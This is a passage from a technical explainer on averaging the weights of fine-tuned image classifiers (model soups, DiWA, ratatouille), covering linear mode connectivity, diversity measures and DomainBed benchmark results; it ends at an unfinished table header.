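All of that evidence comes from images. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that fine-tuned text classifiers behave differently. They fine-tuned models on MNLI, CoLA and QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, and found large barriers between some pairs. On each task, the models formed distinct clusters and were connected within a cluster but not between clusters.

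The clusters also generalised differently. On MNLI under distribution shift, models in one cluster behaved as if they ignored word order, while those in another relied on rules of thumb about syntax. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) describes a related theoretical result, that two models that cannot be linearly connected are mechanistically dissimilar, roughly meaning they reach their predictions in different ways.

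DiWA and ratatouille are designed to average models that make different errors, but Juneja and colleagues' results suggest that models with very different strategies may be the ones that cannot be averaged. An ensemble could still combine them. A shared pre-trained start is therefore a reason to expect connectivity, but connectivity still needs to be tested.

### Testing the claims behind ratatouille

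To test whether auxiliary featurisers are connected, Ramé and colleagues took pairs of featurisers fine-tuned on different datasets and gave both the same classifier, a linear probe trained on the original ImageNet features. They then interpolated between the two featurisers, without fine-tuning on the target task, and measured accuracy on the held-out domain. They used the DomainBed datasets and two medical datasets chosen to be difficult, RxRx (microscope images of cells) and Camelyon (images of tissue that may include tumours).

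The strict condition held for the reported pairs under distribution shift, and accuracy usually arched above the straight line. The quality of the individual featurisers depended on the auxiliary task. For OfficeHome, the featuriser trained on DomainNet did best, followed by those trained on TerraIncognita and then RxRx. When a pair is this unequal, the average can pass the test and still be less accurate than the better model.

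In a test closer to what ratatouille does, Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned on the target task from each featuriser and interpolated between the finished networks. The condition usually held here too. Even a run that started from the featuriser trained on cell images could improve the averaged model on OfficeHome.

They repeated the test in several other settings:

- **Vision transformers.** The condition also held for a ViT-B/16, a different architecture from the ResNet-50 in the main experiments.
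- **Several auxiliary tasks in a row.** Some starting points had gone through two auxiliary datasets, one after the other. The target runs were still connected in most cases.
- **Three models.** The mean of three sets of weights does not lie on the line between any two of them, so connected pairs do not ensure a good average. Ramé and colleagues therefore interpolated between the mean of two models and a third. The results matched those for pairs, including the failures.
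- **In-distribution data.** The condition held except in some cases with RxRx as an auxiliary task, but the arches were flatter, as the variance account predicts.

Based on these results, the paper suggests that connectivity may be inherited, meaning that if two starting points are connected, the networks fine-tuned from them will be too. It leaves a proper study of this to future work.

### Why averaged features still make sense

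One explanation is that fine-tuned networks behave almost linearly in their weights. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, studied models fine-tuned on different tasks from a common pre-trained checkpoint. If φ(x; θ) stands for the features at some layer, they found that often

φ(x; (1 − λ)θ_a + λθ_b) ≈ (1 − λ) · φ(x; θ_a) + λ · φ(x; θ_b)

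at every layer. They call this cross-task linearity, and conjecture that such networks work approximately as linear maps from weights to features.

Connectivity follows if the approximation is good enough. Suppose both models use the same linear classifier w. Applying w to both sides of the approximation shows that the network with averaged weights gives the same outputs as an ensemble of the two models. With a convex loss, such as squared error or the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss of an averaged output is never higher than the average of the two losses. There is then no loss barrier between the models, although accuracy could still drop a little.

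The barriers that Juneja and colleagues found show that cross-task linearity cannot hold closely for all fine-tuned models. Cross-task linearity describes what happens when averaging works, and Zhou and colleagues trace it to pre-training, but a practitioner can't tell from this alone which models will satisfy it.

The same approximation shows why the classifiers matter. Suppose that the two models have classifiers w_a and w_b and features φ_a and φ_b, and that the features average perfectly. The network with averaged weights then computes

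½(w_a + w_b) · ½(φ_a + φ_b),

which applies each classifier to the other model's features as well as to its own. The ensemble computes ½(w_a φ_a + w_b φ_b). Subtracting one from the other gives

f_WA − f_ENS = −¼ · (w_a − w_b)(φ_a − φ_b).

The gap disappears if either the classifiers or the features are the same, but it can be large if both differ. The runs in ratatouille already have different features, so it starts them all with the same linear probe to keep their classifiers from differing too.

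### Where the connection broke

Ramé and colleagues report two kinds of failure for target runs from different starts. In the first, accuracy along the line fell below the interpolated accuracy when RxRx, the cell-image dataset, was one of the two auxiliary tasks and the target was TerraIncognita or Camelyon. The second occurred on VLCS when LabelMe, one of its four photograph collections, was the held-out domain.

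For the failures with RxRx, they conjecture that target runs stay connected as long as either the auxiliary task or the target task is similar enough to the pre-training task. Their results fit this pattern:

| | Target close to ImageNet (OfficeHome) | Target far from ImageNet (TerraIncognita, Camelyon) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither auxiliary task is RxRx | connected | connected |
| One auxiliary task is RxRx | connected | not connected |

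They speculate that similarity to pre-training prevents feature distortion, the damage Kumar and colleagues described, and so keeps the weights inside a shared low-loss region. Two unfamiliar tasks in a row could push a network out of that region. They also guess that larger architectures and larger pre-training datasets might make this less likely.

The evidence for the conjecture is thin. Both failures involve the same auxiliary dataset, RxRx, so they may reflect something peculiar to it. Ramé and colleagues do not measure similarity between tasks. Their grouping of TerraIncognita with Camelyon is also questionable, because TerraIncognita consists of animal photographs, which are common in ImageNet. A stronger test would use several distant auxiliary datasets and rank them by similarity before training any models.

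The two failures are also evidence against a general rule that fine-tuned networks inherit connectivity from their starting points. The auxiliary featurisers passed their own connectivity test under distribution shift, so connected starting points seem to have led to disconnected networks.

LabelMe doesn't fit the conjecture, since its images are ordinary photographs. The problem there may have little to do with different starting points, because a uniform soup of runs from one starting point also scored lower than a single selected run (62.8% against 64.4%).

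Someone who wants to recycle a model from an unusual domain can fine-tune from it once, average the result with a model from an ordinary run, and test the averaged model on validation images. Greedy selection performs a similar check automatically. Neither check can rule out a barrier that appears only under distribution shift.

### Different classifiers and extreme hyperparameters

The DiWA experiments show other ways that weight averaging can fail. Ramé and colleagues compared weight averages with ensembles on OfficeHome, holding out the art domain, and relaxed one condition at a time. Here, "same classifier" means that every run shares one random classifier.

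| Starting classifier | Hyperparameters | Weight average of 20 (%) | Ensemble of 20 (%) | Weight average of 60 (%) | Ensemble of 60 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all runs | mild | 67.3 | 66.1 | 67.7 | 66.5 |
| Different for each run | mild | 65.0 | 67.5 | 65.9 | 68.5 |
| Same for all runs | extreme | 56.6 | 64.3 | 59.5 | 64.7 |

Using different starting classifiers raised the accuracy of the models' ensemble but lowered the accuracy of their weight average. The models had therefore learned something useful from their different starts that averaging their weights did not preserve.

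A network with two weights shows how this can happen. Let f(x) = vbx, where b is the featuriser and v the classifier, and let the target output be x. Two fine-tuning runs begin with the pre-trained feature b = 1, but one has v = 2 and the other v = −2. Gradient descent in very small steps takes the first run to about v = 1.82 and b = 0.55, and the second to about v = −1.82 and b = −0.55. Both networks compute x exactly, and so does their ensemble. But the averaged weights are both zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. This happens because b changed sign in the second run to match the negative v. If both runs had started from v = 2, they would have ended at the same point.

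Sharing a classifier helps even when the classifier is random, as in the first row (67.3%). A shared linear probe did better, with 68.4%.

Extreme hyperparameters did far more damage. These came from DomainBed's original ranges, which are wider for the learning rate, the batch size (8 to about 45) and weight decay (up to 10⁻² instead of 10⁻⁴). The ensemble of 20 lost 1.8 points compared with mild settings, presumably because some runs were poor. The weight average lost 10.7 points, so most of its drop must come from the averaging. Averaging 60 runs recovered about three of those points, but the average remained well below the ensemble.

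To study the learning rate separately, Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of pairs of runs and compared each average with the ensemble of the same two runs. The further apart the two learning rates were, the more the runs' predictions differed, but when the gap was too large, the weight average no longer matched the ensemble, as the locality term would suggest.

Other differences between runs did not cause this problem. Ramé and colleagues combined runs from different data splits, and also mixed runs with different training objectives: ordinary fine-tuning, a version of Mixup that blends images from different domains, and CORAL, which trains the network to produce features with similar statistics in every domain. Averages of 20 runs with a single objective scored between 67.3% and 67.8%, while an average that mixed all three scored 68.4%. With 60 runs, the mixture scored 69.1% and the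 best single objective scored 68.4%. These gains are small compared with the variation between repetitions, but mixing objectives showed no sign of creating a barrier.

Whether runs can be averaged depends on how they differ, not only on how much. In these experiments, new data splits and objectives added diversity without preventing averaging, but runs with new classifiers or very high learning rates did not average well. Ratatouille's auxiliary tasks usually don't prevent averaging either, provided that the runs share a classifier.

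### Separately pre-trained networks

Most networks available online do not share an ancestor, and directly averaging networks without a shared ancestor usually fails, partly because their hidden units are usually in different orders. Even a layer with ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, so averaging may combine a unit that responds to fur in one network with a unit that responds to wheels in the other.

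Frankle and colleagues cite earlier work that found curved paths of nearly constant error between good networks trained from different starting points. But the mean of two networks' weights lies on the straight line between them, where the error can be very high.

Permutation alignment tries to put the units in matching order before averaging. For networks A and B with the same architecture, it works roughly as follows:

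1. For each hidden layer, compare every unit of B with every unit of A, using either their weights or their outputs on the same images.
2. Find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.
3. Reorder the units of B accordingly. If P_ℓ is the matrix that reorders layer ℓ, its weights W_ℓ become P_ℓ W_ℓ P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ. The second factor compensates for the new order of the layer below, so B's predictions do not change.
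4. Average A with the reordered B.

Suppose a layer has two units. A's first unit has similarity 0.2 to B's first and 0.9 to B's second. A's second unit has similarity 0.8 to B's first and 0.7 to B's second. Keeping B's order gives a total similarity of 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, while swapping B's units gives 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, so the method swaps B's units. In the earlier example of two networks that differ only by a swap of two ReLU units, alignment would undo the swap, and the average would work as well as either network.

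Alignment can't help if a feature in one network has no counterpart in the other. On the chest X-rays, Neyshabur and colleagues compared features with centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that ignores the order of the units. Two fine-tuned networks scored between 0.16 and 0.82, depending on the layer. Two networks trained from random weights scored below 0.05 at every layer, so reordering their units would not have made their features match.

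Transformers pose a further problem because their attention layers have many more equivalent forms. Attention compares parts of the input using the product QKᵀ of two weight matrices. For any invertible matrix R, replacing Q with QR and K with K(R⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged. For example, reversing the sign of every entry in both matrices leaves the network's output unchanged, but averaging the original matrices with the reversed ones gives zero. Matching units one to one does not undo such changes.

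Recent work goes beyond reordering. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) studies when different attention weights compute the same function and applies this to linear mode connectivity. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) studies connectivity through the identifiability of individual neurons.

Even when alignment removes the barrier between two networks, their average can be less accurate than the better of the two, and an ensemble of the original networks needs no alignment. In 2023, Ramé and colleagues noted that alignment might one day make a shared ancestor unnecessary, but that it had not yet made models more accurate. The gains from soups, DiWA and ratatouille all come from networks with a common pre-trained ancestor, so it remains safer to average models that share one.

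## Measuring diversity between models

DiWA and ratatouille both depend on averaging diverse models. In this literature, models are diverse if they tend to fail on different examples, so that each can make up for some of the others' errors. This diversity keeps the covariance term in DiWA's error formula low.

Two networks can have very different weights and no diversity. In the earlier example of two swapped ReLU units, the swap changes every weight but no prediction. Networks with nearly identical weights can also disagree often. Suppose a classifier labels an image "dog" when a score exceeds a threshold, and two copies differ only in that threshold, 0.49 in one and 0.51 in the other. If a third of the test images score 0.50, the copies disagree on all of those images. The best models for averaging would have similar weights and different errors, so researchers need to measure weight distance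 and diversity separately.

### Counting shared and separate errors

The simplest measures compare two models on the same labelled test images. Let N11 be the number of images that both models classify correctly, N00 the number that both get wrong, N10 the number that only the first gets right, and N01 the number that only the second gets right.

The main ratatouille experiments use the Q statistic, which the statistician Udny Yule introduced in 1900:

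Q = (N11 · N00 − N01 · N10) / (N11 · N00 + N01 · N10).

*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compares Q with nine other measures. Q lies between −1 and 1, and its expected value is 0 when the two models' errors are statistically independent. It is positive if the models tend to get the same images right, and negative if they tend to make errors on different images. Because Q falls as diversity rises, Ramé and colleagues report 1 − Q, which ranges from 0 to 2.

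The DiWA experiments mostly use the error ratio, the number of different errors divided by the number of simultaneous errors. The ratatouille paper credits this measure to Aksela (2003), in *Comparison of Classifier Selection Methods for Improving Committee Performance*. Ramé and colleagues explain that a higher ratio means the models are less likely to err on the same inputs, so in the notation above it is

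error ratio = (N10 + N01) / N00.

With more than two models, both measures become averages over all the pairs. Twenty models, for example, make 190 pairs.

The table shows five made-up pairs. Every model in it is 70% accurate on 1,000 images.

| Pair | N11 | N00 | N10 | N01 | 1 − Q | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical errors | 700 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair A | 600 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
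| Pair B | 550 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 0.43 | 2.0 |
| Independent errors | 490 | 90 | 210 | 210 | 1 | 4.7 |
| No shared errors | 400 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 2 | no limit |

In pair A, when one model gets an image wrong, the other also gets it wrong two times out of three. In pair B this happens half the time. At least one model is right on 850 images in pair B, against 800 in pair A, so pair B leaves more room for improvement. In both pairs, the models' errors still overlap much more than they would if they were independent.

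The two measures can disagree when models differ in accuracy, because more accurate models can have a higher error ratio without their errors being any less correlated. If two models have independent errors and both have accuracy p, the expected error ratio is 2p/(1 − p). This is 3 for models that are 60% accurate and 18 for models that are 90% accurate, although Q is zero in both cases.

Neither measure depends on which wrong label a model predicts. In Lin and colleagues' example of the brown dog on grass, one model predicts "cow" and the other "camel". Both measures count this as a shared error, but averaging the two predictions gives the right answer.

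### Comparing features

A third measure compares the features that two networks compute instead of their answers. It is the complement of centred kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity score that Neyshabur and colleagues used on chest X-rays. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the same n test images through both networks and record each image's features just before the classifier.
2. For each network, fill an n × n matrix with the dot products between the features of every two images. A large entry means that the network represents those two images similarly.
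3. Centre both matrices, so that every row and column sums to zero. Call the results K and L.
4. Compute CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖), where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The diversity is 1 − CKA.

Suppose two networks each compute a single feature for three images. The first network's feature takes the values 0, 0 and 3, so it groups the first two images together. The second network's feature takes the values 0, 3 and 3, so it groups the last two. Subtracting the means gives (−1, −1, 2) and (−2, 1, 1). CKA is 3²/(6 × 6) = 0.25, so the diversity is 0.75. If the second network had computed 0, 0 and −6 instead, the diversity would be zero, because changing a feature's sign or scale doesn't change how it groups the images.

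This measure of feature differences needs no labels, but a difference in features matters only if it affects the predictions. Two networks can recognise dogs by different features and still misclassify the same dogs.

### What makes fine-tuned models differ

Ramé and colleagues compared pairs of models from more and less similar training procedures, using both the error ratio and the feature measure. They trained on three domains of OfficeHome and tested on art. Checkpoints from a single run were the most alike. Two separate runs with ordinary settings produced more diverse models, and four further changes increased the diversity again:

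- drawing hyperparameters from more extreme ranges;
- starting from different classifiers;
- training on different data;
- using different training objectives.

The first two often make the weights impossible to average, as described in the previous section, so they are more useful for ensembles. The other two are safer for weight averaging.

Each random split of DomainBed sets aside a fifth of the images for validation, so about 80% of the training images in one split are also used for training in another. Even so, runs from different splits were more diverse than runs from the same split. This is one reason averaging 60 runs from three splits works better than averaging 20 from one, although Ramé and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the larger number of models.

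Training with different objectives had a particularly clear effect on the features. CORAL explicitly trains features to be similar across domains and ordinary fine-tuning does not, so it is unsurprising that their networks represent images differently.

Ratatouille adds another source of diversity, the starting point. Ramé and colleagues compared three kinds of pair on OfficeHome, again with art held out: both runs started from the plain ImageNet weights, both started from a model further trained on DomainNet, or one run started from each. The mixed pairs were the most diverse. Mixing the starts also increased diversity on other DomainBed datasets, whether measured by 1 − Q or by the error ratio. The effects were largest on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita.

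The difference between mixed and unmixed pairs lasted throughout the 5,000 steps of target training, so fine-tuning on the same task did not erase the effect of the models' starting points, at least within the standard training time.

### Diversity and the gain from averaging

To test whether averaging more diverse models improves accuracy more, Ramé and colleagues assembled sets of two to nine OfficeHome models, some from a single run and some from different runs. For each set, they computed the diversity and the gain, which is the accuracy of the averaged network minus the mean accuracy of the individual models. They then fitted a straight line relating gain to diversity, separately for each number of models.

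Averaging improved accuracy more when the set of models was more diverse. With nine models, the slope of accuracy gain against diversity was 0.297 per unit of the error ratio and 0.179 per unit of the feature measure. If these slopes express accuracy as a fraction between 0 and 1, a set with an error ratio 0.1 higher gains about three percentage points more. The two slopes are not comparable because the error ratio has no upper limit, while the feature measure cannot exceed 1.

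Both slopes increased with the number of models, as DiWA's theory predicts. Ignoring the locality term, subtracting the error formula for an average from the formula for a single model gives

expected reduction in error = ((M − 1)/M) · (var − cov).

The factor multiplying the difference between var and cov grows from ½ with two models to 8/9 with nine, so the same amount of diversity should give nearly 1.8 times the gain with nine models as with two. This prediction is only approximate here, because the formula is for squared error and the experiment measured accuracy.

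Part of the relationship is true by construction. Models with identical predictions and nearly identical weights cannot gain anything from averaging, so the gain must be near zero at the low-diversity end of the line. The low-diversity sets also tended to come from a single run, so they may differ from the others in other ways, such as how long their members had trained.

The evidence also covers few domains. Ramé and colleagues found the same pattern on PACS, but there too the held-out domain was art. The ratatouille paper reports a positive linear relationship between 1 − Q and the gain, again on the art domain of OfficeHome. Its results on other datasets show that different starts increase diversity, but not that greater diversity goes with a larger gain.

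### Mixing two starting points

Deliberately varying the models gives better evidence than a correlation. Ramé and colleagues averaged sets of models fine-tuned on OfficeHome, in which a share μ had first been trained on DomainNet and the rest started directly from ImageNet weights. All the models in a set had the same starting point when μ was 0 or 1. Accuracy on the Art domain was highest near μ = 0.5. When only two models were averaged, the best pair had one from each starting point.

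The number of mixed pairs follows a similar curve. Eight models form 28 pairs. If all eight have the same start, no pairs are mixed. With one model from the other start, 7 pairs are mixed, and with two, three and four, the number rises to 12, 15 and 16. If mixed pairs are what lowers the covariance, most of the benefit should come from the first few models with a different start, and an exactly even split should matter little.

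The starting point also affects each model's individual accuracy, which might explain the result. On art, the run with the best validation accuracy scored 65.3% with inter-training and 63.9% without it. This comparison is rough, because the inter-trained runs came from all five starting points and the scores varied by about one percentage point between repetitions. But DomainNet contains paintings, so it would be natural for models trained on it to do better on art.

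Better individual models alone would not produce a peak in the middle, however. If one start simply gave better models, accuracy should improve steadily as its share grew and be highest when every model came from it. A simple equation combines the two effects:

accuracy = c + sμ + kμ(1 − μ).

Here c is the accuracy at μ = 0, s is the advantage of starting every model from DomainNet training, and k is the strength of the benefit from mixing. If k is greater than |s|, accuracy peaks between the two ends, at μ = ½ + s/(2k). With s = 1 and k = 10, for example, the best share is 0.55, and the even mixture is 2.5 points better than the mean of the two unmixed averages. A peak near 0.5 therefore suggests that the benefit from mixing was large compared with the difference between the starts.

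This is the strongest evidence in the two papers that diversity itself improves the averaged model, although it comes from one pair of starting points and one test domain. It also does not show what kind of diversity is needed. The DomainNet models may have contributed knowledge of artistic styles while the ImageNet models preserved more general features. Mixing two starting points trained on the same auxiliary dataset with different random seeds would be a useful control. Fuller and colleagues' self-supervised starting points, which were all trained on the same images, come closer to isolating the effect of diversity.

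Ramé and colleagues also measured diversity on ID images from OfficeHome. Using different starting points increased diversity there too, but it remained lower than on art. This fits the smaller gains from averaging on ID data, since averaging can correct less when the models already agree.

It also makes the mixture hard to tune. In averages of eight models, ID and OOD accuracy were not correlated as μ varied, even when a start trained on PACS replaced the ImageNet one. The DomainBed protocol provides only ID images for validation, so someone following it could not identify the best share, and an even split is a reasonable default.

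Greedy selection has the same problem because it also relies on ID validation accuracy. On TerraIncognita, it scored 49.2% with ratatouille, against 51.8% for uniform selection. Ramé and colleagues attribute the gap to greedy selection keeping only a few runs, which reduced diversity. Greedy selection isn't always worse, however, since it did better than uniform selection on PACS and OfficeHome.

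### Doubts about diversity as a predictor

Researchers were combining classifiers long before they averaged the weights of deep networks, and some doubted that measuring diversity helped much. Kuncheva and Whitaker ran four experiments on how ten diversity measures relate to each other and to the accuracy of an ensemble. They note that theory connects diversity to accuracy in some special cases, but conclude that their results raise doubts about whether the measures are useful for building ensembles in practice.

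One of the special cases is a formula by Kagan Tumer and Joydeep Ghosh, which Kuncheva and Whitaker discuss. It concerns added error, the error above the lowest rate that any classifier could achieve. If L classifiers each have added error E, and δ is the correlation between their errors, averaging their outputs gives

added error of the ensemble = E · (1 + δ(L − 1)) / L.

With 20 classifiers, the ensemble keeps 5% of the added error when δ is 0 and 52.5% when δ is 0.5. The formula behind these figures closely resembles DiWA's, with δ in the role of the covariance. But its derivation assumes that a classifier's probability estimates for different classes are independent, which cannot be true because the estimates must add up to one. It also assumes that all the classifiers have the same error.

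Shipp and Kuncheva tested ten measures against ten ways of combining classifiers, on two datasets, with ensembles of three classifiers that each used different input features. Only two measures correlated reasonably well with the combined accuracy, and only when the classifiers were combined by majority voting or naive Bayes. These were the double-fault measure, the share of examples that both members of a pair get wrong, and a measure of difficulty based on how the number of correct classifiers varies from example to example. Shipp and Kuncheva did not find this surprising, because both measures are indirectly connected to accuracy. The error ratio has a similar connection, since its denominator is the number of double faults.

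Pairwise measures have a more basic limitation. In one experiment, Kuncheva and Whitaker enumerated groups of classifiers that are each 60% accurate on 30 objects. The following example uses the same accuracy and number of objects, with two groups of three models that decide by majority vote.

| Number of images on which | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| all three models are right | 12 | 6 |
| exactly two are right | 0 | 18 |
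| exactly one is right | 18 | 0 |
| none is right | 0 | 6 |
| the majority is right | 12 (40%) | 24 (80%) |

The errors can be spread evenly, so that every model is right on 18 images and every pair in both groups has N11 = 12 and N00 = N10 = N01 = 6. The two groups then have the same individual accuracy, the same 1 − Q (0.67) and the same error ratio (2.0). No measure based on these four counts can distinguish the groups, even though one is twice as accurate as the other.

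Both groups also have the same squared error. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the error on an image is the squared difference between the group's mean score and the ideal score of 1. Averaged over the 30 images, it is 0.27 for both groups. Under a theory of squared error like DiWA's, the groups would therefore be equally good, even though one group's majority vote is more accurate. The example shows that measured diversity need not determine accuracy, although real models are unlikely to produce such a neat contrast, and weight averaging is closer to averaging probabilities than to counting votes.

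The older doubts and the newer results partly concern different questions. Kuncheva and Whitaker compared diversity with the accuracy of the whole group, while the DiWA paper compares it with the gain over the average member. A diverse set might have a mean accuracy of 60% and gain five points, while a more uniform set has a mean of 66% and gains two. The more diverse set would then have the larger gain but the lower final accuracy, 65% against 68%.

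In the DiWA paper, different initial classifiers and extreme hyperparameters both made ensembles more diverse. The different classifiers also made the ensembles more accurate, but extreme hyperparameters made them less accurate, which Ramé and colleagues attribute to weaker individual models.

Choosing models by their measured diversity is rarely practical. Computing Q or the error ratio under distribution shift requires labelled images from the new distribution, and someone who has those can measure the averaged network's accuracy directly. The feature measure needs only unlabelled images, but even those are unavailable in DomainBed. A researcher can still vary the data, the objective or the starting point in advance, which tended to increase diversity in these experiments, and check on ID validation images that the averaged network is still accurate.

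## Results on out-of-distribution image benchmarks

Ratatouille reached a mean accuracy of 68.1% on DomainBed, compared with 63.3% for the published result of plain fine-tuning. Most of this 4.8-point difference comes from better fine-tuning and from averaging, which an ordinary model soup also provides. Starting the runs from different auxiliary models added only about half a point.

### DomainBed scores with a ResNet-50

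Ramé and colleagues compared methods that each use 20 fine-tuned networks per held-out domain and data split. Plain fine-tuning, inter-training and fusing keep only the network with the highest accuracy on ID validation images, while ensembles, soups and ratatouille combine all 20. The versions marked † combine all 60 networks from the three splits. The moving-average row comes from the DiWA paper, in which Ramé and colleagues averaged checkpoints within each run and kept the best run.

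| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, published | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning, authors' runs | 85.9 | 78.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 44.3 | 65.6 |
| Moving average along one run | 87.8 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 46.6 | 67.1 |
| Ensemble | 88.1 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 67.2 |
| Soup, uniform | 88.7 | 78.4 | 72.1 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 67.6 |
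| Soup, greedy | 88.0 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| Soup, uniform † | 89.0 | 78.6 | 72.8 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 68.0 |
| Inter-training | 89.0 | 77.7 | 69.9 | 46.7 | 44.5 | 65.6 |
| Fusing | 88.0 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 46.7 | 44.4 | 65.8 |
| Ensemble of inter-trained models | 89.2 | 79.0 | 72.7 | 51.1 | 47.2 | 67.8 |
| Ratatouille, uniform | 89.5 | 78.5 | 73.1 | 51.8 | 47.5 | 68.1 |
| Ratatouille, greedy | 90.5 | 78.7 | 73.4 | 49.2 | 47.7 | 67.9 |
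| Ratatouille, uniform † | 89.8 | 78.3 | 73.5 | 52.0 | 47.7 | 68.3 |

### Where the improvement comes from

The next table divides the difference between published plain fine-tuning and uniform ratatouille into three steps, in percentage points.

| Step | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better fine-tuning set-up | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
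| Averaging 20 runs | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Auxiliary starts | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Changes other than combining models account for 2.3 points, almost half of the improvement. In the DiWA paper, Ramé and colleagues scored 64.6% with plain fine-tuning from a random classifier and 65.6% from a linear probe. The linear probe thus adds 1.0 point, mostly on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. The other 1.3 points come from the rest of the set-up, including the narrower hyperparameter ranges. On DomainNet, accuracy rose by 3.2 points even without the linear probe, probably because the runs were three times the standard length.

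Anyone who compares a new averaging method with the published 63.3% therefore risks crediting averaging with the effects of better fine-tuning.

Averaging adds 2.0 points, and a moving average along a single run provides 1.5 of them. Combining 20 separate runs adds only another 0.5, and using auxiliary starting points then adds about the same amount again.

The paper reports standard deviations over the three data splits for each dataset, but not for the mean across datasets. The reported values range from 0.2 to 0.6 for the uniform soup and from 0.1 to 0.4 for uniform ratatouille. If results on the five datasets vary independently, the difference between the two means has a standard deviation of about 0.17. Ratatouille's lead of 0.5 is nearly three times that, so the choice of split is unlikely to explain it.

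However, this calculation leaves out how much the scores would change with a new pool of auxiliary models, because Ramé and colleagues trained their pool only once. With 60 runs, ratatouille's lead over the soup shrinks to 0.3 points. The 60-run soup also nearly matches the 20-run ratatouille, so tripling the number of ordinary runs brings almost the same benefit as changing where they start.

### Differences between datasets

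Three-quarters of ratatouille's gain over a soup comes from PACS and OfficeHome. Uniform ratatouille beat the uniform soup on 16 of the 22 held-out domains, tied on two and lost on four.

On DomainNet, ratatouille's lead was only 0.1 points, and no domain changed by more than 0.4. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the starting point matters less when the target dataset is large and training is long. DomainNet has more than nine times as many images as the other four datasets together, so the auxiliary models added relatively little. Averaging still worked well there, and the soup scored 3.1 points higher than plain fine-tuning.

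The overall change on VLCS was small because Ratatouille beat the soup by 0.4 to 1.2 points on three of the four photograph collections but lost by 2.0 points on LabelMe, where linear mode connectivity fails.

| Method | LabelMe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, authors' runs | 64.4 |
| Ensemble | 64.9 |
| Ensemble of inter-trained models | 64.7 |
| Soup, uniform | 62.8 |
| Ratatouille, uniform | 60.8 |
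| Ratatouille, uniform † | 60.4 |

The two ensembles show that the individual networks did not cause the low accuracy of weight averaging on LabelMe. Averaging the predictions of the inter-trained networks gave 64.7%, while averaging their weights gave 60.8%. Adding more runs to the weight average made it slightly worse. Even averages along a single run scored about a point below the published plain result, so varied starting points worsened a problem that weight averaging already had on this dataset.

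### When greedy selection helps

The effect of greedy selection on OOD accuracy varies widely. The table shows how many points accuracy changes when greedy selection replaces uniform selection. Robust ratatouille is the variant that averages weights along each auxiliary run before target training begins.

| Pool of runs | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
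| Soup, random classifier | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.5 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Soup, linear probe | −0.7 | +0.1 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Ratatouille | +1.0 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −2.6 | +0.2 |
| Robust ratatouille | +1.0 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −1.3 | +0.2 |

For ratatouille, greedy selection starts with the run that has the highest ID validation accuracy, which is also the run that inter-training keeps. On PACS, this run scored 89.0% on the held-out domains, three points more than the best-validated plain run, and adding other runs to the average raised accuracy to 90.5%. On TerraIncognita, the first run scored 46.7%, nearly four points less than the best-validated plain run. Greedy selection raised this to 49.2%, while averaging all 20 runs gave 51.8%.

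This may be because ID accuracy is a better guide to OOD accuracy on PACS than on TerraIncognita. A starting point that helps a network recognise cartoons and paintings can also help it recognise sketches, so on PACS the best runs on the training domains tend to be good choices for the held-out one. On TerraIncognita, the validation images come from the same camera locations as the training images, so a run can do well on them by learning the backgrounds, which doesn't help at a new location.

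The loss of diversity that Ramé and colleagues blame probably contributes too, but it does not by itself explain why greedy selection helped on PACS.

The runs in an ordinary soup all start from the same point, so differences in their ID accuracy are a weaker sign of which features they learned. Dropping runs therefore mostly loses some of the benefit of averaging, as it did on PACS and OfficeHome. Greedy selection can still help when the pool contains poor runs, as it did on TerraIncognita when the runs started from a random classifier. There it scored 50.5%, compared with 48.9% for uniform selection.

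It also helped on Camelyon, the tumour-detection dataset, which comes from WILDS, a benchmark of distribution shifts that arise in practice. Holding out each of its five hospitals in turn, Ramé and colleagues obtained these means:

| Selection | Soup (%) | Ratatouille (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 94.3 | 94.6 |
| Greedy | 95.1 | 95.4 |

The choice between uniform and greedy selection made more difference than the choice of method. Uniform selection is the safer default for ratatouille because nobody can tell from in-distribution data whether a new problem will behave like PACS or TerraIncognita. On the five DomainBed datasets, uniform selection scores at most one point below greedy selection, whereas greedy selection can lose 2.6 points to uniform.

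### Similar images or varied models

Ratatouille's auxiliary data include sketches, clip art and paintings, which resemble several of the held-out domains. Ramé and colleagues say that auxiliary tasks help both because they are similar to the target task and because they add diversity. Separating these effects matters because a method that benefits from training on similar images should help less on an unfamiliar domain.

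The scores for individual domains give some indication. The first column of numbers in the next table compares two single networks, so it cannot reflect diversity within an average.

| Held-out domain | Inter-training minus plain fine-tuning | Ratatouille minus soup |
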